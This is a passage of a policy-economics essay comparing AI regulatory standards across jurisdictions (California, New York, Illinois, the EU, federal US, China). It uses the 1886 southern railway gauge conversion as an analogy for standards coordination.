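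A powerful government can get its own standard adopted by moving first. If A writes its standard into a law that is hard to repeal, B has to choose between a benefit of 7 from adopting that standard and 5 from keeping its own. A can also penalize B for keeping a separate standard. Once a converter exists, a penalty of more than 1 would be enough to make B switch.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that countries do best in international standards bodies when their domestic institutions can settle on one position early and present it effectively. For product standards, European countries usually have a single national body that does this, while the United States has many competing ones. In accounting, the United States had the advantage because one body already set its rules. By this argument, the United States is poorly placed to shape a common AI standard,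 because it belongs to the International Network but the states whose laws bind frontier developers (California, New York and Illinois) do not.

Rules can also spread without negotiation. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford names five conditions under which companies apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. The jurisdiction must have a large market, a capable regulator and a willingness to set strict rules. Companies must be unable to avoid the rules by moving, and they must find it cheaper to make one version of their product for all markets.

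AI evaluations meet the last condition only in part. A developer usually trains a model for the whole world, so a European demand for better tests or more detailed compute records could change how the developer works everywhere. But it can still send one report to Brussels and a different one to California. Bradford also describes how other governments copy EU laws, but California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all chose a compute threshold of 10²⁶, not the EU's 10²⁵.

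### The southern railways in 1886

Economists often illustrate the problem with railway gauges, the distance between the rails. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) uses them as one of several cases of poor coordination in markets where theory suggests one standard should win. In the early 1880s, nearly all US railways outside the South used a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, while most track in the South had a 5-foot gauge. Chief engineers had chosen the gauges when hardly anyone expected a national network.

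The railways could already convert cars from one gauge to another by lifting each car with a steam hoist at the border between gauges while workers replaced its wheel assemblies. This took only a few minutes per car, but whole trains could wait in a queue, and cars on mismatched wheels had to travel slowly and were more likely to tip over on curves. One southern railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent $33,355 on gauge breaks in 1885, equal to 21% of its net income, not counting delays and lost business.

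On 31 May and 1 June 1886, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of southern track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch wider than the standard but close enough for trains to pass freely. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, calculates that the share of southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

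Gross models the decision with two railways, one at the border and one further inland. If the border railway converts alone, the break moves to where the two railways meet. If the inland railway converts alone, freight for its customers must cross two breaks. When conversion costs more than the border railway would save by acting alone, but less than each would gain from a joint change, there are two equilibria: both convert or neither does. The coordination problem is the same as in the game above, but there is much less conflict over whose standard to use because the rest of the country had already settled on one.

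A cartel made the coordination possible. Southern railways and steamship companies had formed it in 1875 to fix prices, and its members agreed on the gauge conversion at meetings in July 1885 and February 1886. Price-fixing also helped the railways pay for the conversion, which Gross estimates cost $1.2 million or more. If they had competed freely, they would have passed the savings on to customers and had no way to recover that cost. The Cincinnati railway's conversion cost about 1.6 times what gauge breaks directly cost it each year, so it could recoup the money in less than two years.

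To measure the effects, Gross compared rail and steamship freight on 52 routes from northern ports, since ships avoided the gauge break. On the shortest quarter of the routes, the railways' average share rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter it fell from 23% to 19%, a change that was not statistically significant. Total freight grew no faster on the shorter routes, where a gauge break added most to the cost. Customers got better service, but the cartel did not lower its prices. Investors expected large gains for the railways at the border. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville had returned 17 percentage points more than the market's overall movement would have predicted.

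The case supports the idea that people can keep separate standards until somebody organises a joint change, but it does not prove that the change needed a cartel. Two large railways had already converted on their own, in 1881 and 1885, and Gross accepts that the others might have followed eventually. Freight records for these routes end in 1890, which may be too soon to show an increase in trade.

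Steam hoists became more expensive to use as traffic grew, because every car had to be lifted. Compute reporting doesn't create the same pressure to standardize, since a developer that keeps good records can calculate a second total for each model at little cost. Evaluations are more like the hoists, because each new model needs another round of tests. Developers could save money by agreeing to use one evaluation, just as the cartel's members saved on hoists, but the public would benefit only if the test was good.

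### Why regulators are not like consumers

Rival AI rules can last because a law works without other states passing similar laws. California's SB 53 applied in full to the developers it covers before any other state's version took effect. Markets with strong network effects, such as telephone service, tend to settle on one standard because users abandon the smaller network. Developers can't abandon a law unless they also give up the market it covers, so no similar pressure eliminates a less popular AI rule.

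Consumers also bear the cost of the standard they choose, whereas governments choose AI standards and developers pay for most of the incompatibility. A regulator may care about those costs because of lobbying or the effect on jobs, but it does not pay them directly. The costs are also small for frontier developers, who can comply with several regimes at once for years.

Unlike telephone users, regulators may benefit from having different standards, because a second test can catch what the first one missed. A government can also change its standard for reasons unrelated to how many others use it, such as an election or a court ruling.

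Katz and Shapiro's car-repair example fits audit standards better than their telephone example. If several jurisdictions require audits against the same standard, more firms will train auditors for it and write software to support them, which should lower the price of audits. The jurisdictions could also learn from each other's court decisions. A government with an unusual standard may struggle to find qualified auditors. This effect is probably weak now because there are so few mandatory audits, but it could favor whichever standard spreads first.

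### New York's convergence on California

New York is the clearest case so far of one AI regime adapting to another. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on the condition that legislators would amend it, according to Cooley. The March 2026 amendments removed the tests based on computing cost and distillation, and copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The table compares other provisions of the laws, based on accounts by Cooley and Morrison Foerster.

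| Provision | New York, original | New York, amended | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Ban on deploying a model | If it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of severe harm | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Transparency report for each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
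| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Ownership disclosure and fee | No | Yes | No |

The timing fits the theory of installed bases. California's law was already in force and required large developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's original law had not taken effect, so few companies could have built much around it. Legislators could change the definition in March 2026 without making much compliance work obsolete, but more would have been lost if they had waited until developers were complying.

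The economics also helps explain which differences remained. Under the original definition, developers would have had to calculate cloud prices and trace distilled models for New York alone. A shorter deadline and an extra disclosure form are a nuisance, but they do not change which models the law covers or require a second safety framework.

However, a desire for compatibility cannot explain all the changes. New York made its law less like California's by removing the whistleblower protections, though New York's general labour law already protects many employees who report dangers. Developers would also have welcomed lower penalties and the end of compulsory audits even if California had never passed a law. A preference for lighter rules does not explain the new transparency reports or the copied wording, so both motives probably shaped the changes.

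The two laws could also drift apart again. New York gave its new AI office broad power to make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, while California's agency has no similar power under SB 53. Illinois copied the same definitions but added the yearly audits that New York had dropped.

### The end of the federal reporting rule

A change of president, rather than competition from another standard, ended the US federal compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the department never finalised the rule.

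Network effects do not explain why the order ended, because a change of president was enough to end it. The order was less than 15 months old and applied to very few companies. If dozens of companies had spent several years building reporting systems, revoking it might have been harder, because some might have asked the new administration to keep the rule or at least replace it gradually.

The order's threshold of 10²⁶ outlasted the order, since the three state laws use the same figure. When several thresholds are possible and none is obviously right, legislators may settle on one that developers already know. This makes coordination easier, but it is not evidence that 10²⁶ is a good measure of danger.

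### Attempts to impose a federal standard

Attempts to override the state laws are examples of imposition, the third route in Farrell and Simcoe's account. A powerful actor can end a deadlock quickly, but Farrell and Simcoe warn that a government may lack technical expertise, come under the influence of the industry it regulates, or get stuck with the standard it chose. So far the federal government has lacked the legal means to impose a standard because Congress has passed no law that overrides the states.

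The threat to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws is an attempt to change states' incentives. Its effect depends on how much a state values its law compared with the money. A large state with strong public support for AI regulation may keep its law and accept the loss, while a smaller one may decide not to pass a law.

Overriding the states would not necessarily create a common standard. If Congress barred state frontier laws without replacing them, American developers would file fewer reports at home but would still have to follow the EU's rules for the European market. Under floor preemption, states would still be free to set different requirements above the federal minimum. Krasner's account fits this dispute better than network effects do, because the main argument is over who has the authority to decide.

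### Why Chinese and Western rules stay apart

Chinese and Western rules show little sign of converging, mostly because the Chinese ones govern what chatbots say in public and the Western ones deal with severe harm. Farrell and Simcoe describe a similar case in wireless technology. Engineers conceived Bluetooth for home networking. It lost that market to Wi-Fi, but the two could coexist because Bluetooth found a different, lasting use in headsets and keyboards.

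In his study of communications, Krasner found that governments that disagreed about basic principles did not create common rules for radio broadcasting. China and the EU disagree at least as deeply about political speech, and each can enforce its own rules on chatbots at home without the other's help. But cyberattacks and engineered diseases, like radio interference, cross borders, and no government can prevent them alone. If Chinese and Western regulators ever share an evaluation, it will more likely test for one of these dangers than for forbidden political speech.
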